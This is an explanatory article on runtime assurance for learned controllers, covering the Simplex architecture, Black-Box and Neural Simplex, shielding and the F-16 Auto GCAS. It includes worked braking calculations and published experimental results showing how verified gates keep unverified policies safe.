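# Running a learned policy alongside a verified executor on the same state: how they diverge, and what separating them secures

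## What the two components do and how their outputs can conflict

Many automated systems split control between two pieces of software. One proposes actions, and may be a neural network trained by trial and error, a large language model, an optimiser or a set of rules of thumb. The other checks each proposal against a written specification and decides what the system actually does. Control engineers call this arrangement runtime assurance, and its best-known form, the Simplex architecture, dates from the 1990s. In reinforcement learning, where programs learn from rewards, a similar approach is called shielding. Developers can make the proposing software as capable and opaque as they like, provided the checking software stays simple enough to prove things about. The two can disagree even when the proposal is a good one.

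*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) gives a small example with learning robots in a simulated warehouse. Each robot has five actions: do nothing, go forward, turn left, turn right, and pick up or put down a shelf. It earns a reward only when it delivers a requested shelf. A separate written rule for the queue requires an empty robot directly in front of one carrying a requested shelf to leave its cell on the next move. Breaking this rule does not reduce the robot's reward, so training on the reward alone puts little pressure on it to comply.

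A checker can sit between the trained program and the robot's wheels. For example, an empty robot is blocking a loaded one, and the program proposes to do nothing. Standing still would break the rule because the robot would stay in the way, even though most people consider it a safe default. The checker compares the proposal with the rule, detects the violation, and sends "forward" to the wheels instead.

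### The parts and their names

The *state* is the set of facts the decision depends on. In the warehouse, these are each robot's position, heading and load, the shelf locations and the list of requests. Software has only a *state estimate*, from sensors or a stored copy, which can be wrong or out of date. The *policy* proposes an action for each state and has not been proven safe. The *executor*, which is formally specified, decides what the system carries out. It contains a *gate*, which admits, changes or rejects each proposal, and usually a *fallback*, a simpler controller or solver that acts when the gate rejects a proposal.

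*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) uses the terms "primary controller" and "backup controller", and the Simplex literature calls the gate a "decision module". Hobbs, Mote and colleagues formally describe the executor as a function that takes the state and a desired input and returns an actual input. It must keep the system within its safety constraints and, as far as that allows, keep the actual input close to the desired one.

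Checking the next state against the rules is not enough, because some rule-abiding states are already lost. Suppose the robot is rolling towards a shelf at speed *v*, the distance left is *d*, and the brakes can take off at most 1 metre per second every second. It needs *v*²/2 metres to stop, so it can still avoid the shelf only if *v*² ≤ 2*d*. At 2 metres and 3 metres per second it has hit nothing, and it will. The *safe set* contains every state in which the requirement holds at this moment, which includes that one. The *recoverable set* is smaller: the safe states from which the fallback can keep the system safe from then on. A sound gate keeps the system inside the recoverable set. (Hobbs and colleagues call these two the constraint set and the safe set, which invites confusion.)

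Gates of this kind are allowed to reject some safe actions, but they must never approve an unsafe one. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) defines the check as a function φ(*s*, *a*) that equals 1 if action *a* is verified safe in state *s*, and 0 otherwise. The function can therefore return 0 for a safe action that has not been verified.

### What a proof covers

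A component is *verified* if someone has proved that it meets a written specification under stated assumptions. Testing gives evidence about the cases someone ran, while a proof covers "every execution the specification admits", as *The Future of Safety for SaMD* (2026), a paper on medical-device software, puts it. Certification establishes that a system conforms to a set of standards, and a certified component may come with no proof.

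What a proof guarantees depends on the exact theorem. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) proved properties of xv6, a small operating system of 6,657 lines, running on a formal model of a RISC-V processor. It follows from their proof that if a user types a command to print "hello world", the system can print only that or one of a few listed errors. The theorem doesn't require any output, so a system that printed nothing would also satisfy it. They found 11 bugs in xv6 and one in the existing processor model. The bug in the model is more instructive, because a proof about hardware applies directly only to a model of that hardware.

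Verifying more of a system can reduce the assumptions its proof rests on, but some always remain. *What the Proofs Assume*, published by the developers of seL4, another verified operating-system kernel, lists the assumptions behind their proof: the hardware behaves as modelled, some 340 lines of assembly code and about 1,200 lines of boot code are correct, and no device overwrites the kernel's memory. The xv6 proof covers boot code, assembly and devices that write to memory, but it still relies on the processor model and the proof checker.

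The specification can also be wrong, because people write it. *SoK: ZKP Security Tools and Verification* (2026) warns that a proof of a misstated theorem passes the checker "while establishing nothing". In *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026), reviewers still have to judge after a successful proof whether the specification is the right one, whether it lists the right properties, and which trust assumptions the result needs.

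For a machine in the physical world, the model of its surroundings is an obvious weak point. Krasowski and colleagues require a model that covers everything the real system might do that affects safety. When the braking robot is 2 metres from the shelf and moving at 2 metres per second, it is just inside the recoverable set according to the proof. On a wet floor that halves its braking, it needs 4 metres to stop, so it hits the shelf even though the proof is still correct for the modelled braking.

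A proof can also cover only part of the executor. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation* (2026) describes a tool that proves a monitor's code correct, but the user supplies the functions that respond when the monitor fires, and the proof assumes that those functions behave correctly. A system could therefore combine a verified monitor with an unverified fallback, and calling the whole system "verified" would hide that.

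### Four kinds of divergence

*Divergence* occurs when the policy and executor give different outputs or hold different state estimates in the same situation. There are four kinds, which have different causes and fixes.

**The policy may propose a forbidden action**, such as driving into an aisle that the rules close to robots. The architecture exists to block such proposals, but a rejection does not show that the policy was wrong. The gate may have raised a false alarm or applied a narrower test than the policy did. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (2026) found such a mismatch in software that keeps small drones apart. The filter tested whether the safety margin would stay positive at the next step, while the policy had learned to manage the encounter over a longer horizon. When the two conflicted, the filter overrode the policy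 on the basis of its one-step test.

**The two components can prefer different permitted actions.** Two routes to the packing station may satisfy every rule, but the policy ranks one first and the executor's planner ranks the other first. The system then needs a way to choose, and a cautious executor can reduce performance. Adalat and colleagues give a minimal example in which two robots each choose 0 or 1, only the pair (1, 1) is unsafe, and the team does best with (1, 0). Suppose a gate judges each robot separately and admits only actions that are safe whatever the other robot does. Both robots are then left with 0, even though the specification also permits the better pair (1, 0).

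The two components' outputs can conflict because they estimate the state differently. Suppose the policy's camera places a pallet half a metre to the left of where the executor's map has it. Each action may be right for the estimate behind it, so comparing the actions does not show which estimate is wrong. *Trust-Aware Sequential Decision Making and Rollout Planning for Resilient Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) studies robot fleets in which an attacker falsifies reported positions. The planner assigns jobs based on the perceived state, but the result depends on the true state.

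Agreement between the two components is also weak evidence that they are right, since both will be wrong if they read the same faulty sensor. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) advises that safety layers use partially independent evidence. Sometimes the sensor doesn't supply enough information to choose the right action. In a runway-taxiing benchmark in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026), a single noisy observation fits several positions that need different steering corrections, and no gate can restore the missing information.

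The policy and the executor can conflict because of timing, even when they agree on where a trolley is. The policy needs a tenth of a second to compute its move, and the trolley has rolled on by the time the robot moves. *FlashVLA* (2026) describes a robot in this position as executing actions "from a robot state the policy never saw".

Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *VLALagBench*, measured how delay affects vision-language-action models, networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. With target objects moving at 0.1 metres per second, a delay of 100 milliseconds, in which the object moves one centimetre, cut success from 71.5% to 40.5% in one task and from 86.5% to 74.0% in another. Part of the loss came from the robot pausing while it waited, and part from old observations. These models issue actions in batches, which makes the observations older still.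 If the robot carries out *H* actions per batch and the delay lasts *L* steps, the average action rests on an observation (*H* − 1)/2 + *L* steps old. With five 50-millisecond actions per batch and a 100-millisecond delay, the average age is 200 milliseconds. The experiments had no gate and counted completed tasks, so they show how delay affects competence but not how it affects safety.

In software, the same problem is called time-of-check to time-of-use. *Mind the Gap* (2025) defines it for language-model agents as a gap between reading a state and acting on it, during which someone or something else changes that state. A gate is as vulnerable to this as a policy is. For example, it can check an account's balance and approve a payment, only for another payment to empty the account before the first goes through.

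### Three ways to resolve a conflict

After an alarm, the executor must still replace the action it will not carry out. It can switch to a different action, alter the proposed one or reject it.

When the executor *switches*, it hands control to the fallback. If the robot is approaching a shelf too fast, a braking routine takes over the wheels and the policy's proposal no longer matters. When the executor *alters* the proposal, it keeps as much of it as the rules permit, for example by capping the speed and leaving the direction unchanged. The usual mathematical form is to choose the action closest to the proposal among all actions with φ(*s*, *a*) = 1. This works well for speeds and steering angles, but less well for a choice between turning left and picking up a shelf, because there is no natural distance between those actions.

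Some systems fall between switching and altering. One filter in *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026) tracks how much room the vehicle would have left if it began braking now. When that room falls below a threshold, the filter mixes the policy's command with a braking command at a fixed ratio. A system can also use both methods. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes altering a single offending action, and switching once the assumptions behind the policy fail or local corrections can no longer keep the system safe.

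To *reject* is to refuse the proposal and request another. This takes time, which a program drafting a database query usually has but a robot rolling towards a shelf does not. Each new proposal also gives a fallible gate another chance to make a mistake. The executor still needs a fallback action in case no acceptable proposal arrives.

Designers can also prevent some conflicts by letting the policy choose only from permitted actions, which is called masking. Krasowski and colleagues compared masking with altering unsafe actions and with replacing them, using a simulated pendulum and quadrotor. All three methods kept the system safe, and replacement performed best on average across five learning algorithms. Masking fails when no action is permitted. In Adalat and colleagues' warehouse, a gate that treats each robot separately can leave a robot with no permitted actions, because whether a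 move clears the queue depends on what the other robot does in the same step.

### The separation claim

The *separation claim* is that the system's safety depends only on the executor, so engineers can replace the policy without making a new safety argument. Hobbs and colleagues put it strongly, saying that an assured mechanism guarantees the whole system's safety for all time, whichever primary controller is used.

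Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* that developers release new versions of learned components much faster than anyone can recertify a complete control loop. In commercial aviation, the threshold for an "extremely improbable" failure is one in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years, so nobody can establish such a rate by flying each new version of a neural network. If the executor keeps the system safe whatever the policy proposes, nobody needs to establish that rate for each version. The safety argument rests on the executor, and a poor policy causes interruptions and unfinished tasks instead of accidents.

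It holds only under certain conditions. The first is *no bypass*, which means that the policy can affect the world only through the gate. Hobbs and colleagues also caution that runtime assurance should raise confidence in a system but does not replace having some confidence in the primary controller.

Real systems fit this pattern to different degrees. Some have a verified executor, but in others engineers have only tested the executor, and the system resembles Simplex only in its layout. *GURU* (2026), a system for engineering and operations work, places a rules engine between learned agents and solvers it describes as "validated", a weaker term than "verified". *ADMITBench* (2026), a benchmark for language-model advice in industrial plants, adopts the separation principle but states that it does not provide the formal guarantees of a verified architecture. In one aircraft collision-avoidance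 system, analysts used the verified part to check the policy before deployment, and the policy runs without it in flight.

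## The Simplex architecture: switching to a verified controller

The Simplex architecture began as a way to install new software in factories without stopping production. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a plant whose research department had found a way to improve yield and quality. The improvement needed only a minor change to the control software, but the technician who wrote it had left the company. The last attempt to modify the software had halted production and cost thousands of dollars, so the line manager refused to risk another.

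The usual protection against failure was to run identical software on several computers and take the majority output. This does not protect against design errors, because every copy has the same ones, and it also hinders upgrades. Upgrading a minority of the computers has no effect because the old majority outvotes the upgraded ones, while upgrading the majority makes the system fail if the new version has a bug.

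Sha and colleagues therefore stopped requiring the outputs to match, since two controllers can give different outputs and both meet the requirements. In their design, monitoring software checks how the plant behaves and removes a controller that breaks the requirements. They demonstrated it on an inverted pendulum, a rod that stays upright only while a controller keeps correcting it. Members of the audience could rewrite the control software while it ran and put in any bugs they liked. According to Sha and colleagues, these changes could improve the control of the pendulum but never degrade it. They give no measurements, but this is already a claim about separation, because the pendulum stayed up regardless of who had written the new controller.

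Sha set out the general idea in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). Crenshaw's 2008 dissertation, which Sha supervised, describes Simplex as a way to pair two algorithms and get the safety of one with the features of the other. Sha's *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* explains it with the example of sorting a list. Suppose engineers have a fast sorting program they cannot verify and a slow one they can. A small verified wrapper lets the fast program rearrange the items but not add, change or delete any, and then checks that the result is in order. If the fast program takes too long or gets the order wrong, the slow one sorts the list. The final list is therefore correct whether a program or a person made the first attempt.

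Controlling a machine is harder because there may be no way to tell whether a single steering command is correct, but software can predict where the command leads. Sha's rule is to reject any command that might make the system unstable and accept the rest. The Boeing 777 works on this principle. Its normal controller is new and complex, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft in states where the secondary controller could keep it stable. Trust in the older laws comes from long experience rather than proof.

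### One control cycle

In Simplex papers, the policy is the "advanced controller" and the fallback is the "baseline controller". In the classical design, engineers verify the fallback and the gate but place no requirements on the policy.

Consider a car travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. The policy may accelerate at up to 3 m/s², the fallback brakes at 6 m/s², and the gate makes a decision every 0.1 seconds. One cycle goes like this:

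1. The sensors supply a state estimate, here the car's speed and the gap to the obstacle. Both controllers and the gate read it.
2. The policy computes an acceleration. The fallback computes its own output, which in this example is always full braking.
3. The gate predicts where the car could be by the next decision if the policy's output went to the wheels.
4. If the car stays safe until then, and the fallback could still stop it from there, the gate passes on the policy's output. Otherwise it passes on the fallback's.
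5. After 0.1 seconds the cycle starts again with fresh readings.

The test in step 4 has two parts, which *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2017) states separately. Every state the system can reach before the next decision must be safe, and every state it can be in at that decision must be recoverable. Both parts are necessary. At 20 m/s the car covers 2 metres per cycle, so a program that predicted only the car's position at the end of the cycle could miss a bollard in between.

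*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) lists three ways to make the prediction. The gate can simulate one step if the machine behaves deterministically, or compute the set of all states that might follow if it doesn't. Engineers can also shrink the recoverable set in advance by the furthest the state could move in one cycle, and have the gate switch whenever the state leaves this smaller set. This last method needs the least computation during operation, but it ignores the action the policy proposed, so it will sometimes reject a harmless one.

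The fallback must also be available when the gate switches to it. Sha requires proof that faults in the policy cannot corrupt the fallback or the switching software, that the fallback runs on time, and that it works correctly under the faults the designers assumed. Otherwise, a policy stuck in an endless loop could use up the processor time that the brakes need. One remedy in the 1995 design is to give the safety software higher priority on the processor.

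### Why the gate has to switch early

Braking at 6 m/s² from 20 m/s, the car needs 20²/(2 × 6) = 33.3 metres to stop. The gate has to take over while the gap is still larger than that, because it acts only every 0.1 seconds. Suppose the gap is just over 33.3 metres at one decision, the gate lets the policy continue, and the policy accelerates as hard as it can. By the next decision, the car has travelled 2.0 metres and its speed is 20.3 m/s. It now needs 34.3 metres to stop but has only 31.3. Even with full braking from that moment, it hits the obstacle at about 6 m/s.

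The gate must therefore allow for one more cycle under the policy as well as for the braking. If *v* is the speed, *a* the policy's greatest acceleration, *b* the braking rate and *τ* the time between decisions, then the policy may continue only if the gap is at least

*vτ* + *aτ*²/2 + (*v* + *aτ*)²/(2*b*).

For this car the sum is 2.0 + 0.015 + 34.3 = 36.4 metres. The extra 3 metres come from the distance covered in one cycle and the longer stopping distance at the higher speed. A gate that checks the actual proposal can sometimes switch later. If the policy proposes to brake gently at 2 m/s², for example, the required gap is only 34.7 metres.

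Switching at the edge of the safe set would be much worse, because the gate would reject only actions that cause a collision within the next cycle. The policy would stay in control until the obstacle was about 2 metres away, and full braking from there would reduce the speed at impact only from 20 m/s to about 19.4 m/s.

Looking a fixed number of steps ahead does not guarantee safety. Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023) give a three-state counterexample in *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*. The policy can move the system from a good state to a middle state that breaks no rule, but from which both controllers lead to disaster. A gate that looks one step ahead approves this move. Looking two steps ahead would catch it, but would still fail on a longer chain of such states. For the car at 20 m/s, a lookahead of 1.7 seconds happens to be enough.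 At 30 m/s it is too short, because the car would cover about 55 metres in that time and needs 75 metres to stop.

The reliable rule is to let the policy act only if the next state is in the recoverable set. Miller and colleagues give a short proof. The system starts inside the set. The gate chooses the policy only after checking that the next state is inside, and the fallback, by definition, never takes the system out. The system therefore never leaves the set and never becomes unsafe.

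This rule can be far too cautious. In another example from Miller and colleagues, the policy alone would keep the system safe for ever, but the gate never lets it act because the policy passes through a state from which the fallback would crash. Similarly, if the car's policy could steer round the obstacle but the fallback could only brake, the gate would force a stop even with the next lane empty, because what the gate permits depends on what the fallback can handle. A fallback that could also change lanes would let the gate permit more of the policy's actions.

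Miller and colleagues tried to recover some of this lost freedom by training a neural network to switch between the controllers. They penalised unsafe states so heavily that the best possible switching rule could never gain by entering one. In simulations of cars and aircraft, the network often left the policy in control over 50% more than gates that used lookahead, although a lookahead gate did better in two of the scenarios. The network caused no safety violations in these tests, while the lookahead gates caused some. However, the mathematical guarantee covers the optimal switching rule, which training may not find. Miller and colleagues chose among networks that had passed their tests, so the gate becomes a second learned component supported by tests rather than proof, which gives up much of the purpose of Simplex.

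The same reasoning applies to quantities other than distance. Phan and colleagues (2017) simulated a small rover that must never run out of power and has no map of the power stations. The gate lets it continue only if the battery could supply enough energy for one more period of driving at full power, a turn, and the drive back over that extra stretch, plus as much energy as the rover has already used since the last station. A full battery held 100 units. The gate switched at 29.07, and the rover reached the station with 0.07 left. The simulation assumed no errors in steering or position, so even a slight detour on the way back could have stranded the rover. The design includes an allowance for such errors, which a real rover would need.

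The prediction can also depend on what others do. In *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*, Musau, Hamilton and colleagues (2022) put a Simplex gate on a one-tenth-scale racing car. The gate computes every position the car could reach over a short period and switches controllers if any of them overlaps an obstacle or another car's predicted path. It predicts that path by assuming the other car keeps its speed and direction. If the other car brakes suddenly, the two may collide even if the calculation is correct.

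### Black-Box Simplex: a safe system from two unverified controllers

Verifying the fallback is often the hardest part of building a Simplex system. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) found a way to avoid that verification in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*. Their fallback produces a plan instead of a single command. The plan starts with the policy's proposed action and ends in a safe state. For the car, it might be "accelerate for 0.1 seconds, then brake until stationary".

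The gate always stores one plan that it has already checked. In each cycle, the policy proposes an action and the fallback builds a new plan around it. The gate tests the new plan against a model of the machine and replaces the stored plan only if the new one passes within the time limit. The system then carries out the first command in the stored plan and removes that command from the plan. When only one command remains, the system repeats it indefinitely.

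Mehmood and colleagues call a plan *permanently safe* if, under any disturbance the model allows, the system meets all its safety requirements at every step of the plan and forever afterwards while repeating the last command. They prove that if the system starts with a permanently safe plan and the gate accepts only permanently safe plans, the system stays safe no matter what the policy and the fallback produce.

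The proof is by induction. The stored plan is permanently safe at the start, and in each cycle the gate either keeps it or replaces it with another permanently safe plan. After the system carries out the first command, the rest of the plan is permanently safe from the new state, because the definition covers every later step. The stored plan is therefore permanently safe in every cycle, and the system only carries out commands from such plans. The proof requires an accurate model and a correct gate check, but it doesn't depend on how either controller behaves, so both can be neural networks with known faults.

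Miller and colleagues list Black-Box Simplex as safe only if every safe state is also recoverable. The theorem doesn't need that condition, because it requires the gate to establish that a plan is safe for ever. A gate that checked each plan only up to its last command would need the condition, because a car could follow a ten-second plan safely and still end it at full speed, one metre from a wall.

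Safety alone is easy to achieve, since a gate that rejected every new plan would satisfy the theorem. Mehmood and colleagues therefore prove a second property, *transparency*: the system carries out the policy's action in every cycle, provided that every action the policy proposes leaves some permanently safe plan available, the fallback finds such a plan whenever one exists, and the gate accepts every permanently safe plan. Real components will often fail to meet these conditions. If the fallback misses a safe plan, the gate blocks an action it could have allowed, which reduces performance but not safety.

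Their first experiment simulated robots crossing a circle to reach the opposite side. With seven robots, the fallback produced a plan at step 11 in which two paths crossed. The gate rejected it, and the stored plan moved the robots apart. With 12 robots, the gate rejected plans 10 times. All the robots reached their targets, and no two came closer than 1.724 units, where the required minimum was 1.7.

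The second experiment used a detailed simulation of F-16 aircraft flying towards a common centre. The fallback was a set of neural networks that advise pairs of aircraft which way to turn. Mehmood and colleagues extended them to larger groups by having each aircraft follow the advice for its closest neighbour. They compared these networks alone with the same networks inside Black-Box Simplex, where the gate required a separation of 1,500 feet.

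| Aircraft | Closest approach, networks alone | Closest approach, Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 feet | 1,602 feet |
| 4 | 5,342 feet | 1,600 feet |
| 15 | two aircraft collided | 1,500.5 feet |

A separation under 500 feet counts as a near mid-air collision, and by that standard the networks alone failed with 3 aircraft and with 15. With 4 aircraft, the networks were safe but sent the aircraft on wide detours, while Black-Box Simplex kept them closer to their direct routes. The 15 aircraft formed a pattern like a roundabout, which nobody had programmed.

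A margin of half a foot is acceptable in a simulation where the gate's model is exact. In real flight, the gate would have to allow for wind and sensor errors by computing a range of possible positions. Mehmood and colleagues did this for the seven robots in about 2 milliseconds, but the robots have only 28 state variables and linear motion. The 15 aircraft have 240 variables and nonlinear motion, and the authors considered such computations intractable for them at the time.

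Even plain simulation can take too long. Their program simulated one aircraft about 55 times faster than real time. At that rate, simulating a minute of flight for 15 aircraft one after another would take about 16 seconds, but the controllers choose a new strategy every two seconds. Late checks don't make the system less safe, because it keeps following the stored plan, but the policy would seldom be in control.

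### Giving control back

In the original Simplex design, a policy that triggered a switch stayed off until someone turned it back on. This rule suits a faulty software upgrade, which engineers would want to remove anyway, but is less suitable for a learned policy that is right nearly all the time. After a single bad proposal, a controller that may only be able to brake would take over for the rest of the journey.

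If control returns to the policy too easily, the system can switch back and forth. Suppose the policy gets too close to a lorry ahead, and the gate hands over to the fallback, which brakes. The gap opens slightly, the state passes the gate's test again, and the policy takes over and accelerates. The gate has to intervene again within a few tenths of a second. Every step is safe, but the ride is uncomfortable and the car makes poor progress.

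The remedy is to make the condition for returning control to the policy stricter than the condition for letting it keep control. The 2019 Neural Simplex paper (Phan and colleagues) offers two versions. In one, the gate simulates the policy for a number of steps and returns control only if no new switch would occur during those steps. In the other, the gate waits until the state is a set distance from the switching boundary.

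They used the distance rule for a simulated rover with a top speed of 0.8 m/s. At full speed, the gate takes control from the policy if the nearest obstacle would be closer than 0.41 metres after the next step. It returns control only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away, which guarantees several steps without another switch. The exact distance made little difference in their experiments. It doesn't affect safety either, as long as the gate never returns control in a state where it would immediately have to take it away again.

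In Black-Box Simplex, by contrast, the gate tests a new plan every cycle, so the policy regains control as soon as one passes.

### Neural Simplex: retraining the policy after a switch

A policy that regains control unchanged is likely to repeat its mistake in the same situation. Phan and colleagues designed Neural Simplex to retrain the policy while the fallback is in charge. The policy keeps proposing actions, which the system simulates but does not carry out. The training program gives a large negative reward to any proposal that would have taken the system out of the recoverable set, and bases the reward for other proposals on how well they serve the task.

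They tested this on the rover by starting it from 10,000 random positions in a field of obstacles. The gate had to intervene in 456 of the runs, and the fallback was in control for 70,974 steps in total, each of which provided one training update. They then ran the original and the retrained policies from the same 1,000 starting positions, without the gate:

| Result in 1,000 runs | Original policy | Retrained policy |
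|---|---|---|
| Proposed an unrecoverable action | 100 | 8 |
| Ran out of time | 35 | 22 |
| Reached the target | 865 | 970 |

Retraining improved the policy more than an extra 3 million steps of ordinary training did, probably because it focused on situations where the policy had failed. However, the obstacles never moved, so these figures show only how well the policy learned one particular field. The retrained policy still failed 8 times, so the gate is still necessary.

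A second test used a simulated artificial pancreas, which delivers insulin to people with type 1 diabetes. The fallback can only turn the pump off, because delivered insulin can't be removed. Phan and colleagues deliberately undertrained the policy. The gate intervened in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the remaining 9,600. When tested without the gate, the original policy reached an unrecoverable state in all 1,000 runs, and the retrained policy in none.

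The penalty was essential in a separate experiment with a simulated pendulum. Phan and colleagues trained some policies without it, replacing each unrecoverable action with the fallback's action and having the policy learn from the replacement. All of these policies proposed an unrecoverable action in each of 1,000 test runs, typically about 15 steps into a 500-step run. Policies that had been penalized for their own unrecoverable proposals completed every run. This is probably because a policy trained only on corrected actions never learns that its own were wrong.

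Simulating each rejected proposal requires a model of the machine and extra computing time. A follow-up, *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022), therefore favors using the fallback's real actions and their results as training data.

Retraining changes the policy while the machine is operating, which would normally invalidate any existing safety case. In Neural Simplex, the safety case doesn't depend on the policy, so it remains valid after every update. Separating the policy from the verified controller is most useful here, but it relies on both controllers having access to the full and correct state. Phan and colleagues state this assumption and acknowledge that reconstructing the state from partial observations is prone to error.

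### The F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system

The best-known relative of Simplex in service, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), overrides a human pilot rather than a learned policy. It entered service on US Air Force F-16s in 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* explains that the system uses the aircraft's position, its performance limits and a digital terrain map to predict whether the aircraft is about to hit the ground. If so, the system switches to its fallback, which is to roll the wings level and pull up at five times the force of gravity. It waits until the last moment so that it interferes as little as possible with low flying.

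Hobbs and colleagues recount that in May 2016, a student pilot flying over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than 10 seconds. The instructor, flying nearby, radioed the student three times to recover. Auto GCAS took over at about the time of the third call and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Popular Science describes two similar cases in Nevada, where the system engaged at about 2,600 and 4,000 feet above the ground. Both pilots regained consciousness during the pull-up and helped complete the recovery.

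Lockheed Martin reported around 2019 that the system had saved 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. It also states that 75% of F-16 fatalities come from flying an intact aircraft into the ground and that the system can prevent 98% of these. The saves are strong evidence that the system works in practice, since an unconscious pilot heading for the ground has few other ways to survive, but they aren't proof. The 98% figure describes what the system should be able to prevent, not a success rate measured in service.

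Auto GCAS also differs from Simplex in that the pilot can override it, which breaks the no-bypass condition. Although an unconscious pilot cannot use the override, a disoriented one can, and Lockheed Martin lists disorientation among the dangers the system addresses. Designers of a learned policy would have little reason to give the policy such an override.

Aviation Week reports that the US Navy will begin fitting the system to two more types of aircraft. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reports that Israel's F-16s will receive it soon.

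Learned policies have also begun to fly the F-16. Ryan (2026), in *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts*, reports that AI used infrared sensor data to guide a modified F-16 into intercept positions against a T-38 jet. Successful intercepts show that the policy can fly the mission, but evaluating a gate on such an aircraft would require data on how often it intervened, how many of those interventions were necessary, and whether it ever acted too late.

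## Shields and safety filters: correcting a neural network's actions one at a time

A *shield*, or safety filter, checks each action that a neural network proposes and changes the action if it fails the check. The network proposes again at the next step, whereas a Simplex fallback may control the machine for many cycles after the gate rejects a proposal. A shield therefore suits a network that is nearly always right.

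In *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2019) found that the best verification tools of the time could not show that a neural controller would stay safe indefinitely in a complex environment. They therefore treated the trained network as an *oracle*, giving it states and recording its actions without examining its internals. They used these records to build a small program that imitates the network, proved the program safe, and ran it beside the network as a shield.

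### Building a shield from a network

Their running example is an inverted pendulum, whose state is its angle *η* and its angular velocity *ω*. An engineer first chooses a general form for the program, called a sketch. Here the sketch is *θ*₁*η* + *θ*₂*ω*, and the computer has to find the two weights. It works in a loop:

1. The program, with both weights at zero, tries to balance a simulated pendulum. At each state along the way, the computer compares the program's action with the network's.
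2. The computer shifts the weights slightly in a random direction and its opposite, then moves them towards whichever version stays closer to the network. Unsafe states carry a large penalty. This repeats until the weights settle, in this case at −12.05 and −5.87.
3. A solver looks for a proof, in the form of a polynomial *E* of the state. *E* must be positive in every unsafe state and zero or negative in every starting state, and it must never increase when the program moves the pendulum from one state to the next.
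4. If the solver finds no such polynomial, the computer halves the range of starting states around one sampled start and tries again with a new program. After a success, it picks a start that no proof covers yet and repeats the process until every start is covered.

If *E* exists, its value starts at or below zero and never rises above it, so the pendulum never reaches an unsafe state. The states with *E* ≤ 0 form an *invariant*, a region that the pendulum never leaves while the program controls it. This region is proved to lie within the recoverable set when the program is the fallback.

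A shield sometimes needs more than one program. For a nonlinear oscillator, the first program's invariant left out some starting states, so the loop built a second program for them. The finished shield chooses between the two with an if-statement. The loop is not guaranteed to end, because the ranges can keep shrinking, but it succeeded on all 15 of Zhu and colleagues' benchmarks.

The network can also help in finding a program to replace it. When Zhu and colleagues limited the force available to the pendulum's controller, they tried many times to train a safe linear program directly and failed, but they quickly found one by imitating the network.

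The shield applies the Simplex rule, with the invariant as the recoverable set. It passes on the network's action if the predicted next state is inside the invariant, and otherwise sends the program's action. The proof therefore holds for any network, including one that chooses actions at random.

The shield's guarantee depends on the model. The shield predicts the next state with the same equations the proof uses, and these assume the action stays constant for each hundredth of a second. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their approximation can be poor for strongly nonlinear systems. Their method can allow for bounded disturbances, but someone has to estimate the bounds. They tested it only in simulation, which could not show whether the equations fit a real machine.

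### How often the shield intervened and what it cost

Each benchmark consisted of 1,000 runs of 5,000 steps, or 5 million decisions. In seven of the 15, the network never failed on its own and the shield never intervened. In the other eight the network did fail, and the shield prevented every violation. These five show the range:

| Benchmark | Failures, network alone | Interventions by the shield | Extra running time |
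|---|---|---|---|
| Four-car platoon | 8 | 8 | 3.2% |
| Pendulum | 60 | 65 | 9.7% |
| Eight-car platoon | 40 | 1,080 | 6.1% |
| Pole balanced on a cart | 47 | 1,799 | 5.6% |
| Oscillator with 18 variables | 371 | 93,703 | 21.3% |

The shield added less than 10% to the running time in every benchmark except the oscillator, and even there it changed fewer than 2% of the network's decisions. In another pendulum test, with a limit of 30 degrees, it changed 414 of 5 million decisions and prevented all 41 violations.

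The number of interventions can far exceed the number of failures because one dangerous episode may need several corrections. In the eight-car platoon, the network often proposed another unsafe action right after a correction, so the shield kept intervening until the cars reached a state the network could handle. All of these interventions were necessary, while in the oscillator 74% of interventions prevented an unsafe decision. Zhu and colleagues attribute the rest to the heavy penalty on unsafe states, which had made the program more cautious and less like the network.

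The small program could control each system alone, but more slowly. On average it took 1,913 steps to steady the cart and pole, compared with 681 for the shielded network. For a simple electric motor the difference was negligible, 12.2 steps against 11.9, so an engineer might reasonably leave out the network.

Separation usually lets engineers replace the policy and keep the executor, but Zhu and colleagues also kept a policy and replaced its shield. They made the pendulum 0.3 kilograms heavier without retraining its network, which then failed 77 times in 1,000 runs. Building a new shield took 581 seconds, while training a network of that size took at least 1,500 seconds. The new shield prevented all the failures, intervening about nine times per run.

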